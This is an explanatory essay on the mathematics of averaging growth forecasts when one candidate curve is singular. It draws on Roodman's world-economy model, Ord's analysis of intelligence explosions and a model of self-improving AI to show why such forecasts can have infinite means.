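# Averaging forecasts when one candidate curve reaches infinity in finite time

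## Which curves reach infinity, and how are they averaged with others?

Several curves will usually fit the same record of past growth, but they can give very different forecasts. Many forecasters therefore assign each curve a probability and average the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. This is routine for most curves, but if one reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does, it can dominate the average even when its probability is small.

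Suppose a quantity stands at 1 today and doubles every year. A forecaster thinks it 90% likely that the doubling will continue, which would bring the quantity to about 1,000 in ten years. The other 10% goes to a curve that starts at the same pace, speeds up, and reaches infinity on some date between 5 and 15 years from now. If that date falls before year 10, the second curve is infinite by then. The average forecast for year 10 is then infinite too, because a small fraction of infinity is still infinity, even though the forecaster is 90% sure the quantity will be near 1,000.

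Researchers have fitted curves of this kind to real data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a hyperbola that reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed, as Gibbs (2026) notes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares a straight line, a hyperbola and other candidates on four measures of AI capability, scoring each curve by how well it predicts data not used in the fit.

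Forecasters average curves because past data often can't show which one is right. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Four trend shapes fit the data about equally well, but the mean date for reaching a 125-year horizon at 50% success was July 2032 under one shape and December 2029 under another.

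### The growth equation

One equation covers both the ordinary exponential and the curves that reach infinity:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the quantity, t is time, s sets the pace, and B is the growth exponent. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) starts from this form to model gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B = 0, the growth rate stays at s however large the quantity gets, and if B = 1, it doubles whenever the quantity doubles.

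When B = 0, the solution is the exponential y = y0·e^(st), where y0 is the starting value. Every doubling takes ln(2)/s, or about 0.693/s, and the value is finite at every date.

For B above 0, collect the terms in y on one side, y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate from the start:

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − sBt

The left side gets smaller as y gets larger, and the right side is a straight line sloping down. A straight line sloping down hits zero, and when y^(−B) hits zero, y is infinite. That happens at

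tc = y0^(−B)/(sB)

which is the singular date. Putting tc back into the solution gives

y = (sB(tc − t))^(−1/B)

A curve that reaches infinity at a finite time tc is called singular. When B = 1, it is the hyperbola 1/(s(tc − t)). The growth rate of any singular curve is 1/(B(tc − t)), so it doubles whenever the time left until tc halves.

The notation varies between fields. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive the same date for AI software that speeds up its own development, writing ε for B. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) gives the same date for populations, writing γ for 1 + B.

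Any B above zero, however small, makes a curve reach infinity in finite time. If a quantity's current growth rate would double it in a year and B = 0.01, it reaches infinity in about 144 years. When a forecaster is unsure of B and expresses the doubt as a smooth spread of values around zero, part of that spread lies above zero, so the forecaster has given weight to curves that reach infinity, perhaps without meaning to.

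### Infinitely many doublings in a finite time

Doubling times show how a curve can reach infinity in finite time. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population that starts at two and initially grows at 2% a year, with the growth rate doubling each time the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the next 17.33, and the next 8.66. After nine doublings, the population is 1,024 and 69.16 years have passed. The infinitely many remaining doublings take only about seven more weeks in total, because 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) adds up to 69.3 years.

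In that example, the growth rate rises in jumps, staying constant until each doubling is complete. In the growth equation, it rises continuously, so the singular date comes sooner. With B = 1 and the same initial growth rate of 2%, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second takes 12.5, and the singular date arrives after 50 years instead of 69.3. For any positive B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum.

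"Doubling time" therefore has two meanings on a singular curve. It can mean how long a doubling would take if today's growth rate held, or how long the next doubling will actually take. Li and colleagues show how much the choice can change the singular date. With an exponent of 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months at today's growth rate, the next doubling actually takes 3.94 months and the singular date is 16.65 months away. If the next doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the singular date is 19.00 months away.

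The formula has no meaningful value after tc, so any value assigned there is a convention. *Financial bubbles* draws the curve at zero after tc, only to mark that the model has stopped. Li and colleagues set the value to infinity from tc onward. For forecasting, infinity is the more natural choice, because the curve passes every finite level before tc and nothing in the equation brings it down again.

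### Faster than exponential, yet always finite

Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, does not always reach infinity in finite time. Every singular curve from the growth equation is superexponential, but Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the converse seems true only because the equation uses powers of y.

Ord lets the speed of growth be any positive function of size, dy/dt = f(y). Growing by a small amount dy takes time dy/f(y), so the time to grow from the starting value to infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) over all larger values. The curve has a singular date if this integral is finite, and otherwise never reaches infinity. When f(y) = y·log(y), the growth rate rises without limit as y grows, but the integral diverges. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of y grows exponentially.

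A double exponential never reaches infinity in finite time, because its doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to converge. If it starts at y = 2, with natural logarithms in the equation, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time and the next ones take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. The first N doublings together take the natural logarithm of N + 1, so a million doublings take 13.8 units and a billion take 20.7. Roodman cites a 1988 model of population and technology by Lee whose solutions are double exponentials and never reach a singularity.

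Ord also gives a gentler example, in which a quantity's monthly growth rate goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month. The quantity grows superexponentially, roughly as e^(0.05t²) with t in months, but it is finite on every date.

Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singular date is the default, because feedback loops take time. Ord concedes that if growth is truly continuous, such growth, for example y·log(y), occupies only a very thin strip between y and y^(1+B). But an AI system that helps build its successor must finish a round of work before the next round can benefit from it. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so growth can't reach infinity by then, whatever finite amount each round adds. A singular date requires round lengths that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Lengths proportional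 to 1/n^1.01, where n numbers the rounds, meet this condition, but lengths proportional to 1/n do not. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Li and colleagues reach a compatible result by a different method, finding that any fixed delay between making an improvement and benefiting from it rules out a singular date in their delayed-feedback models.

The argument is mathematically sound, but how much it helps depends on the length of the shortest round. If the minimum is a year, the curve over the next decade looks quite unlike a hyperbola, but if it is an hour, the curve could follow the hyperbola nearly all the way up and be finite only in the sense that the double exponential is.

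The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, so whether growth counts as superexponential can depend on the scale. But taking logarithms does not change a singular date, because when y goes to infinity its logarithm does too.

### Weights, mixtures and tails

The probability a forecaster gives to one candidate curve is its model weight, w. The weights are never negative and they add up to one. The usual way to combine the candidates is to average their probabilities. For two candidates,

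F(y) = w·F1(y) + (1 − w)·F2(y)

where F1(y) and F2(y) are the chances, under each candidate, that the quantity will be at most y. The result is a mixture. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of work on the subject, traces this rule, under the name "linear opinion pool", back at least to Stone in 1961.

A mixture can be pictured as a two-stage draw that picks a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and then picks an outcome from that candidate's forecast, so each outcome comes from a single candidate. If one candidate puts nearly all its probability near 1,000 and the other near a million, the mixture has a hump at each and almost nothing in between. *Forecast combinations* shows that the mixture's mean is still a compromise, equal to the weighted average of the candidates' means.

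Quantiles are found by inverting F. The 90% quantile is the value below which 90% of the forecast's probability lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. The median of a mixture generally differs from the weighted average of the candidates' medians.

If one of the candidate curves is singular, the mixture may put some probability at infinity. That probability is w times p, where w is the curve's weight and p is the chance, under that curve, that the singular date falls before the forecast date. For example, if w is 30% and p is one in three, the mixture puts 10% of the probability at infinity, and the cumulative probability F(y) levels off at 90% as y grows.

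The tail index describes how likely finite but enormous outcomes are. In many distributions, for large y, the chance of exceeding y falls in proportion to y^(−a), where a is the tail index. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the general definition, which lets the proportionality factor vary slowly with y, and show that standard distributions of this type have an infinite mean when a is 1 or less.

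One of their examples is 1/U, where U is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The result exceeds 100 only if U is below 0.01, which has a 1% chance, and it exceeds 1,000 with a 0.1% chance, so the tail index is 1. Outcomes between 1 and 10 contribute 2.3 to the mean, as do outcomes between 10 and 100 and in every tenfold band after that. Because there are infinitely many bands, the mean is infinite even though each draw is finite.

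### The running example

The forecast from the beginning is for the value of a quantity y in year 10, and y is 1 today. Both candidate curves have a growth rate today of 0.693 a year, which would double y every year if the rate stayed constant.

The exponential has a weight of 90%. Its central path is 2^t, which reaches 1,024 in year 10. The error around that path is log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. The error is about a factor of 2, so roughly two-thirds of the probability in year 10 lies between 512 and 2,048. A log-normal tail falls off faster than any power of y, so this candidate has a finite mean.

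The singular curve has a weight of 10%, and its singular date is equally likely to fall at any moment from 5 to 15 years ahead. The date is the only thing uncertain about it. Because y starts at 1, s is 0.693, and the formula for the singular date becomes tc = 1/(0.693·B). Turned around, it gives the exponent for each date:

B = 1/(0.693·tc)

So B is 0.29 for a date 5 years away, 0.14 for 10 years and 0.096 for 15. In terms of tc alone, the curve is y = (1 − t/tc)^(−0.693·tc). Its first doubling takes 10.9 to 11.6 months, depending on the date, so "doubles yearly" slightly understates its growth.

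With a singular date exactly 10 years away, the two central paths compare as follows.

| Year | Exponential | Singular curve, tc = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 122 |
| 8 | 256 | about 70,000 |
| 9 | 512 | about 8.5 million |

After two years an observer with noisy data would struggle to tell them apart.

The example uses a 10% weight and an even spread of dates to keep the arithmetic easy. Its exponents are fairly low compared with the 0.39 that Li and colleagues use for illustration and Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55 for gross world product. At the example's current pace, those values would put the singular date within four years. The example also uses the same weights for every forecast date, a simplification that *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) adopts to keep the problem tractable. With F1 for the exponential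 and F2 for the singular curve, the forecast for year 10 is F(y) = 0.9·F1(y) + 0.1·F2(y).

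## Why does the averaged forecast have no finite mean?

In the running example, the singular date has a 50% chance of falling before year 10 and the singular curve has a 10% weight, so the year-10 forecast assigns a 5% probability to infinity, which makes its mean infinite. The mean can also be infinite for other reasons, some of which remain when the forecaster excludes the infinite outcomes or even drops the singular curve.

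### Probability at infinity

For any number M, however large, the 5% of outcomes at infinity exceed M. No outcome in the example is negative, so the mean must be at least 0.05·M. Since 0.05·M can be made larger than any finite number, the mean cannot be finite.

For other weights the bound is w·p·M, which grows without limit as M rises, so no weight above zero gives a finite mean. For example, if w is one in a billion and p is one half, the mean is at least 500,000 when M is 10^15.

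Whether the averaged forecast has a finite mean depends on whether the singular date can fall before the forecast date. In the running example, it can't fall before year 4. The singular curve can reach at most about 265 by then, and its mean is about 50, so the mixture has a finite mean. For a forecast of year 6, the same candidates with the same weights give a mixture with an infinite mean.

The same is true of fitted models. In Roodman's preferred model, the median date at which gross world product reaches infinity is 2047. A forecaster who gave that model a 10% weight would therefore assign a 5% probability to infinite gross world product in 2047.

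Even slight doubt about B also makes the mean forecast infinite. Suppose the current growth rate is 0.693, as in the example, and the best guess for B is zero, which gives exponential growth. The error in that guess is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If B is above 0.144, the curve reaches infinity before year 10, and the chance of that is about 0.2%. For year 20, the cutoff drops to 0.072 and the chance rises to about 7.5%.

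### Infinite or undefined

The mean is infinite if the forecaster counts the curve as infinite from tc onward, as Li and colleagues do. Putting a later date into the formula gives something else. After tc the term sB(tc − t) is negative, and the formula raises it to the power −1/B. What comes out depends on B:

- With B = 1 and s = 0.693, the value one year after tc is −1.44.
- With B = 0.5 the power is −2, which turns the negative number positive. The value one year after tc is 8.3, which looks like an ordinary forecast and means nothing.
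- With B = 0.55, and with most other values, the formula has no real answer. Software typically returns an error value, and any average that includes it is an error too.

In the last case the mean is undefined because some of the values to be averaged don't exist.

The hyperbola, B = 1, can have an undefined mean even though the formula returns a number on both sides of tc. *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves that if a variable has a continuous, positive density at zero, the density of its reciprocal falls as x^(−2) for large positive and large negative x. The hyperbola is proportional to 1/(tc − t), so its density falls the same way if tc − t meets that condition. If the forecaster keeps the negative values, the positive outcomes contribute plus infinity to the mean and the negative ones minus infinity, so the mean is undefined. In a simulation, the running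 average never settles because every draw that lands close enough to tc moves it far up or down.

Simulations that advance in small time steps never reach infinity, because each step adds a finite amount. As Roodman notes, they stop only when the numbers become too large for the computer to store. The forecaster then has to decide what to do with the stopped runs. Dropping them seems like a natural fix, since every remaining run has a finite value.

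### Discarding the infinite runs

Dropping those runs usually leaves an infinite mean. To see why, call the forecast date T and hold s and B fixed, so that the doubt about tc comes from the starting level or from shocks along the way. A surviving draw has a singular date later than T, and its value at T is

y = (sB(tc − T))^(−1/B)

This exceeds a large number Y only if the singular date comes very soon after T:

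tc − T < Y^(−B)/(sB)

Let g be the probability density of tc at T, and suppose it is positive. The chance that tc lands in such a narrow window is about g times the width of the window:

P(y > Y) ≈ g·Y^(−B)/(sB)

Keeping only the surviving draws divides this by a constant, the chance of surviving, and does not change the power of Y. So the surviving draws have tail index B, and their mean is infinite whenever B is 1 or less.

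*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* states that, in general, if a quantity u has a distribution that passes through zero, the density of u^(−γ) falls at large values as a power law with exponent 1 + 1/γ. Here u is the time left until tc and γ is 1/B, so the density falls as y^(−(1+B)) and the chance of exceeding y falls as y^(−B).

Roodman's model also produces a tail index of B. It adds random shocks to the growth equation, so y^(−B) varies randomly instead of following a straight line, and y reaches infinity when y^(−B) hits zero. Among paths that have not yet hit zero, y^(−B) has a finite, positive density just above zero. Converting that density back to y introduces a factor of y^(−B−1), which gives the index of B.

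A smaller B means gentler acceleration but produces a heavier tail, because 1/B is the power in the formula for y. Halving the time left until tc multiplies y by 2^(1/B), which is 2 when B is 1 (a hyperbola), about 3.5 when B is 0.55 and about 120 when B is 0.144. A curve with a low B therefore has more of its growth still to come when tc is close.

With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B, the chance of exceeding y falls by a factor of about 45 for every thousandfold rise in y. Each thousandfold band of outcomes adds about 22 times as much to the mean as the band below it, because its values are 1,000 times larger but only about 45 times less likely, so the sum grows without limit.

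The running example is more extreme. Its B varies with the singular date, but only curves that reach infinity just after year 10 produce enormous values in year 10, and their B is close to 0.144, which is the tail index. Even the slowest singular curve, which reaches infinity in year 15, has reached about 91,000 by year 10. The table gives the chances for the singular curve's surviving draws.

| Value in year 10 | Chance that a surviving draw of the singular curve exceeds it |
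|---|---|
| 1 million | 52% |
| 1 billion | 13% |
| 1 trillion | 4.1% |
| 10^15 | 1.4% |
| 10^18 | 0.5% |

Far out in the tail, each thousandfold rise in the value cuts the chance by a factor of only 2.7.

A finite simulation always returns a finite average for these draws, which can hide the lack of a finite mean. With 100 surviving draws of the singular curve, the largest is typically around 10^17 and makes up nearly all of the average. With 1,000 draws, the largest is typically around 10^24. This tenfold increase in draws multiplies the typical largest draw by about 8 million, so running more simulations doesn't reduce the error as it usually would. At B = 0.55, the same increase multiplies the typical largest draw by about 66, so it grows more slowly but still without limit.

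The heavy tail can also make the mean infinite without any probability at infinity. In the running example, the forecast for exactly year 5 has no probability at infinity because no singular date comes before then. Its mean is still infinite because the curves about to reach infinity have a B of 0.29.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the density of tc must be positive at the forecast date. If a forecaster were sure that no singular date would fall in the year after T, the surviving draws would have an upper bound and so a finite mean, but it is hard to think of evidence that would justify such a gap. Second, B must be 1 or less, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. For world population, Roodman cites Kremer's 1993 estimates of 1.03 and 1.22, either of which gives the surviving draws a finite mean but an infinite variance. Roodman's own fit to world population gives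 0.56.

Roodman also considers a version of the model in which paths that reach infinity immediately bounce back. No probability then stays at infinity, so the forecaster has nothing to discard. But for the parameters at which both versions are plausible, the bounce concentrates paths at very large values, and the tail index falls below B. The version in which paths stay at infinity fits the data better.

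### The mean of the logarithm

Forecasters of growth often average logarithms instead of the quantities themselves, which gives a finite mean for most heavy-tailed distributions. This works for the draws that have not reached infinity. If the chance that y exceeds Y falls as Y^(−B), the chance that log y exceeds z falls as e^(−Bz), and an exponential tail always has a finite mean. The model's distributions are built from gamma-distributed variables, and Roodman's formulas for the logarithm of such a variable also give finite means and variances.

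In the running example, the surviving draws of the singular curve have a mean natural logarithm of 15.8, which corresponds to a value of about 7.2 million. The exponential's draws make up about 95% of all survivors, and including them lowers the mean logarithm to 7.4, or a value of about 1,630. This is higher than the exponential's central value of 1,024 but of the same order of magnitude.

The overall forecast still has 5% of its probability at infinity, and the logarithm of infinity is infinite, so the forecast's mean logarithm is infinite for the same reason its mean is. This is also true after taking the logarithm again, or after any other transformation that grows without limit.

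The figure of 1,630 is therefore narrower than the forecast the forecaster set out to make, because it covers year 10 only in cases where the singular date has not yet come. It leaves out the cases in which the singular curve grew fastest.

### Random timing makes the mean infinite at every date

The running example has a finite mean until year 5 because the forecaster is certain that the singular date won't come sooner. If progress itself is random, there may be no initial period in which the mean is finite.

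Li and colleagues model AI software that improves in separate steps. Each improvement multiplies capability by some factor. The wait for the next improvement is random, and its average length shrinks as capability grows. The time until the singular date is the sum of infinitely many waits, and this sum is certain to be finite when the growth exponent is positive.

Any of those waits can turn out much shorter than its average, and a run of short waits can bring the singular date forward to next year or next week. The probability that it falls before a given deadline shrinks faster than any power of the time allowed as the deadline gets closer, but it stays above zero for every future deadline. Capability therefore has an infinite mean at every future date, and Li and colleagues point out that even its mean logarithm is infinite.

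The probability involved depends on the size of the steps. Their illustration keeps the growth exponent at 0.39 and uses the same current average rate of logarithmic growth throughout. Without randomness, these values give the earlier figure of 16.65 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average singular date (months) | Chance that it comes within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
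| 10% | 17.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 20% |

All four rows give an infinite mean for month 12. In the last two rows, a forecaster has good reason to care about the outcomes that cause it. In the first row, those outcomes are so unlikely that the infinite mean is almost useless as a guide to what to expect.

Roodman's model has the same property, because its shocks can push a path to infinity in any length of time, however short. With the preferred parameters and a start in 2019, the chance of reaching infinity is roughly 10^(−240) within one year and about one in a billion within ten. Strictly speaking, the model therefore had no finite mean even for 2020.

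Randomness alone does not make the mean infinite. When the growth exponent in Li and colleagues' model is zero, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, and only finitely many arrive in any finite time. If the improvements are also of equal size, mean capability grows exponentially and stays finite at every date.

### Exponential growth with an unknown variance

Even the exponential candidate has a finite mean only because of an assumption about its errors: they are log-normal with a known spread, a standard deviation of 0.69 in the logarithm. If the logarithm of a quantity is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the quantity itself has the mean

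e^(μ + σ²/2)

The mean forecast for the exponential is about 1,300. It is higher than the median of 1,024 because an upward error adds more than a downward error by the same factor takes away.

In practice nobody knows the variance. A forecaster estimates it from past data, and a careful one averages over the values it might have. With the usual assumptions about the unknown variance, this turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape in the middle but heavier tails. The density of a Student-t falls only as a power of x, while e^x grows exponentially, so the average of e^x is infinite. The formula above gives the same result, because the probability of large variances falls too slowly to offset the growth of e^(σ²/2).

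The economist John Geweke worked out the consequences in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001). CRRA, or constant relative risk aversion, is a standard assumption in economics that the benefit a person gets from consumption is proportional to a power of consumption or to its logarithm. Geweke concluded that whether expected utility exists can depend on small changes in the assumed distributions or in prior information.

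Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty* that expected utility depends on the average of e^(kx), where x is the logarithm of consumption and k depends on the person's aversion to risk. If x has a Student-t distribution, that average does not exist for any k other than zero. The same argument applies directly to forecasts, because the ordinary mean of a quantity whose logarithm is x is the case k = 1. Weitzman's theorem about catastrophic risk relies on the same divergence.

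More data thins the tails of the Student-t, but they still follow a power law, so the mean never becomes finite. Ñíguez and colleagues report Geweke's finding that even the log-normal case has no finite mean once people learn from data, whatever their prior beliefs. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a forecaster who starts out certain that the variance is below some limit keeps a finite mean, since e^(μ + σ²/2) is then bounded for any given μ. But the forecaster chooses the limit, and the mean depends on that choice.

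As a different remedy, Ñíguez and colleagues replace the Student-t with a normal density multiplied by a polynomial, which can be skewed and have more probability in its tails than a normal distribution. Far enough out, the normal density shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so the average of e^(kx) exists for every k. This restores a finite mean by assuming that the extreme tail is thin, and they acknowledge that data often can't distinguish between the competing distributions. The change would not give a singular curve a finite mean, because that curve's infinite outcomes don't come from the error distribution.

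The two kinds of infinite mean can involve very different probabilities. Suppose the forecaster in the running example had estimated the exponential's standard deviation from ten past observations, giving a Student-t with nine degrees of freedom. The chance that the exponential exceeds a million in year 10 would then be about 2 in a million, compared with around 10^(−23) under the normal distribution. The tail would have to extend to around 10^14 before it contributed about as much to the mean as ordinary outcomes do, and the chance of exceeding that value is about 2 in 100 billion. The singular curve, by contrast, puts 5% of the forecast's probability at infinity.

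## What does a predicted infinity say about the world?

In the running example, the forecast for year 10 puts 5% probability on infinity. Ord is unsure whether any researcher who models runaway AI progress this way believes the quantity will really become infinite. These researchers typically expect growth to leave the curve before the singular date. Where the 5% belongs depends on what happens after that, and people who take these curves seriously disagree about it. On a few measures, however, a real system could reach an infinite value.

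### A change of regime

In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted singular curves to very long records of human growth. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, quotes their view that singularities never occur in reality and that a predicted one signals "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime", like the phase transition from water to steam. Roodman explains the idea with classical physics, which works well until speeds approach that of light. A factor it leaves out then becomes too large to neglect.

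On this view, growth has to leave the curve before the singular date, but the curve doesn't show how long before. World population left very early. The hyperbola of 1960 had its singular date in November 2026, but the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. If population had stayed on the hyperbola, it would have been growing by about 15% a year in 2020.

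How large the economy gets depends heavily on when it leaves the curve. Roodman fitted a smooth curve to gross world product that reaches infinity in 2047. On that curve, output is $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, so an economy that leaves the curve one year before the infinity is about 60 times as large as one that leaves it ten years before.

A forecaster who accepts this interpretation should put no probability at infinity. The 5% becomes the chance that the singular curve is right about growth so far but stops applying by year 10. It is a minimum, because a curve with a singular date after year 10 may also have stopped applying by then. The curve does not describe growth after it stops applying, so the forecaster needs another source for that part of the forecast. Until the forecaster has one, the mean is unknown rather than infinite.

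Discarding only the infinite draws also makes the remaining ones suspect. They still include draws that are about to reach infinity, where the curve is least likely to hold.

### Instability, upward or downward

Roodman draws a broader conclusion from a model of the whole world economy. The model was meant to test the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. Roodman's main data series runs from 10,000 BCE, when gross world product was $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion.

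The model is a stochastic diffusion, meaning a growth equation with a random shock at every instant. Roodman writes it informally as

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + shock

where δ is a constant rate of growth or decay that does not depend on the size of the economy. Shocks have lasting effects, because growth always continues from wherever the last shock left the economy. In some simulated histories the economic takeoff comes thousands of years early.

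The model takes the level at one date and gives a probability distribution for the level at the next. Roodman chose the parameters that made the recorded sequence most likely, counting the oldest observations about a third as much as modern ones. The preferred version uses roughly one observation per decade after 1950 so that short-term ups and downs don't distort the long-run estimate.

This fit produced the B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and the median singular date of 2047 (standard error 8 years). Under this fit, starting from the 2019 level, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 10^(−69). With observations back to a million years BCE, the median is 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the recent data are per decade or annual.

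The figure of 10^(−69) assumes that the model's equation has the right form, because Roodman's simulations allow for random events and imprecise parameters but not for an error in the equation itself. In a mixture, the model's weight should reflect that doubt. A forecaster who gives the model a weight of 10% will put a probability of about 10% on infinity for the distant future, and would do so even if the figure were one in a thousand instead of 10^(−69).

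There is good reason for such doubt, because the model's errors come in runs, which would not happen if the model were right. The fit looks excellent when histories are simulated from 10,000 BCE, with recorded output mostly staying between the 40th and 60th percentiles. But Roodman also refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, and checked how surprising the next observation was. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's forecast distribution, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, and observations since 1960 have been low.

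Recent growth has fallen far short of the curve. With a B of 0.55 and a singular date of 2047, the formula for a smooth singular curve gives a growth rate of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year.

Roodman still doesn't dismiss the infinity, because steady growth is hard to explain. Standard economic models produce it by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate set from outside the model. If the modeled society instead invests part of its output in technology, as it does in factories and schooling, its economy either grows to infinity in finite time or decays towards zero. Under broadly plausible assumptions, it usually reaches infinity. Roodman concedes that the slower growth of recent decades could be permanent, but thinks it could also be a pause of a century or so.

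Roodman names three things that the model leaves out and that would matter more and more as growth sped up:

- Innovation and reinvestment take time, whereas the model treats them as continuous and instantly effective. That may be harmless when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour.
- People change how much they consume and invest when circumstances change. The model fixes these responses in advance.
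- Production depends on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

Roodman added natural resources to a simulation in which inputs such as labor, capital and technology produce output, part of which is reinvested in them. Resources start out plentiful and slowly renew themselves, but production uses them up. At first the renewal helps growth and brings the takeoff forward by about 1,000 years. Then output rises so fast that depletion outpaces renewal, resources plummet, and output falls to zero.

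Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, partly because people would probably respond to the depletion. But it shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years, much as a singular curve does, and then collapse. Roodman therefore interprets the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could spike, plunge or do both.

Some of the averaged forecast's probability at infinity may therefore belong near zero. If all 5% moved there in the running example, the median for year 10 would fall from about 1,130 to 1,024, and the lowest 5% of the forecast would be collapses. The mean would still be infinite, because the surviving draws of the singular curve have an infinite mean. Roodman gives no odds of a spike versus a plunge, so the forecaster has to choose the split.

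### Feedback that takes no time

The growth equation assumes that every gain immediately speeds up further gains. Roodman illustrates how much this assumption matters with a simplified economy, where output is the product of two numbers, the level of technology and the stock of everything else. Both start at 1, so output is 1. Each generation, both numbers grow by an amount equal to the economy's output. In the first generation, both rise by 1, to 2, and output rises to 4. In the next, both rise by 4, to 6, and output reaches 36.

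Two more generations take output to 1,764 and then to about 3.3 million. Output keeps accelerating but is finite after any number of generations. If the same economy reinvests continuously, each input x follows dx/dt = x², whose solution is a hyperbola, and output reaches infinity after exactly one generation, when the economy that reinvests once a generation has an output of 4.

Its doubling time also shrinks towards zero. Output doubles twice in the first generation and nearly 11 times in the fourth. Ord therefore separates the doubling time from the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Only the generation time determines whether there can be a singular date.

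Besides round lengths with a finite sum, a singular date requires gains that add up to infinity. Ord proves that the two conditions together are sufficient. Large gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly, as two of Ord's examples show:

- In the first loop, round n lasts 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2^A. There is no singular date. But if A starts at 1, it exceeds 10^600 after four rounds, which take about 2.1 units of time.
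- In the second loop, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. The singular date comes after about 100.6 units. With a hundredth of a unit left, capability is still only about 920.

For any practical purpose, the loop that never reaches infinity is far more explosive than the one that does. The probability a forecast places at infinity can therefore be a poor measure of how extreme the forecast is.

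Ord describes Ray Solomonoff's 1985 thought experiment, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that generation times in real feedback loops can keep shrinking towards zero. Designing a new technology for making chips can take decades, and developing better methods for training a model takes months. An AI system can revise the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly.

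Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened the rounds, continue as a fast exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. A curve that reaches infinity in finite time might describe the first phase well, but not the later ones.

A fixed delay also prevents capability from reaching infinity in finite time when progress is otherwise continuous. Li and colleagues calculate that if an improvement starts to help only after a deployment time D, the logarithm of capability in the long run grows by a constant factor r in every period of length D. With their illustrative values, an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

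Without the delay, those values give a singular date 16.65 months away. With the three-month delay, and with capability assumed constant before the start, the equation gives only about a tenfold gain by then. After three years the gain is around 5,000-fold, compared with 256-fold for steady doubling every 4.5 months. The delay slows growth at first, but growth is still much faster than exponential later.

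The proof that growth stays finite requires all feedback to pass through the delay. Li and colleagues point out that it does not cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel. For AI, the conclusion therefore depends on whether any self-sustaining part of the research process can use its own improvements without delay.

If every channel has a delay, the forecast should put no probability at infinity, and the 5% moves to finite values. The forecast's mean can still be infinite. Suppose the forecaster is unsure of the delay D and gives positive probability density to values arbitrarily close to zero. After what would have been the singular date, a very short delay produces a double exponential with a very short doubling time. The chance of exceeding a huge value Y then falls only in proportion to 1/log(log Y). Raising Y from 10^100 to 10^10,000 cuts that chance by less than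 half, so the mean is infinite.

To get a finite mean, the forecaster has to set a firm minimum for the delay and keep the other parameters within limits. The mean will then depend heavily on that minimum, much as it depends on the cap when a forecaster caps the forecast.

### Measures on which infinity is possible

An economy can't produce infinite output, but a machine that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures. Ord uses the machine to explain what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. If failures occur at a constant average rate and the mean time between them is m hours, the chance of getting through an hour without one is e^(−1/m). That chance is 37% when m is 1 hour, 99% when m is 100 hours and 100% when m is infinite.

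Similarly, if an AI system's success rate stays above 80% no matter how long the task is, its 80% time horizon has no finite value.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the trend in time horizons to eventually go to infinity. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases this on the argument that AI systems will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. The group acknowledges that the argument depends on how one interprets time horizons.

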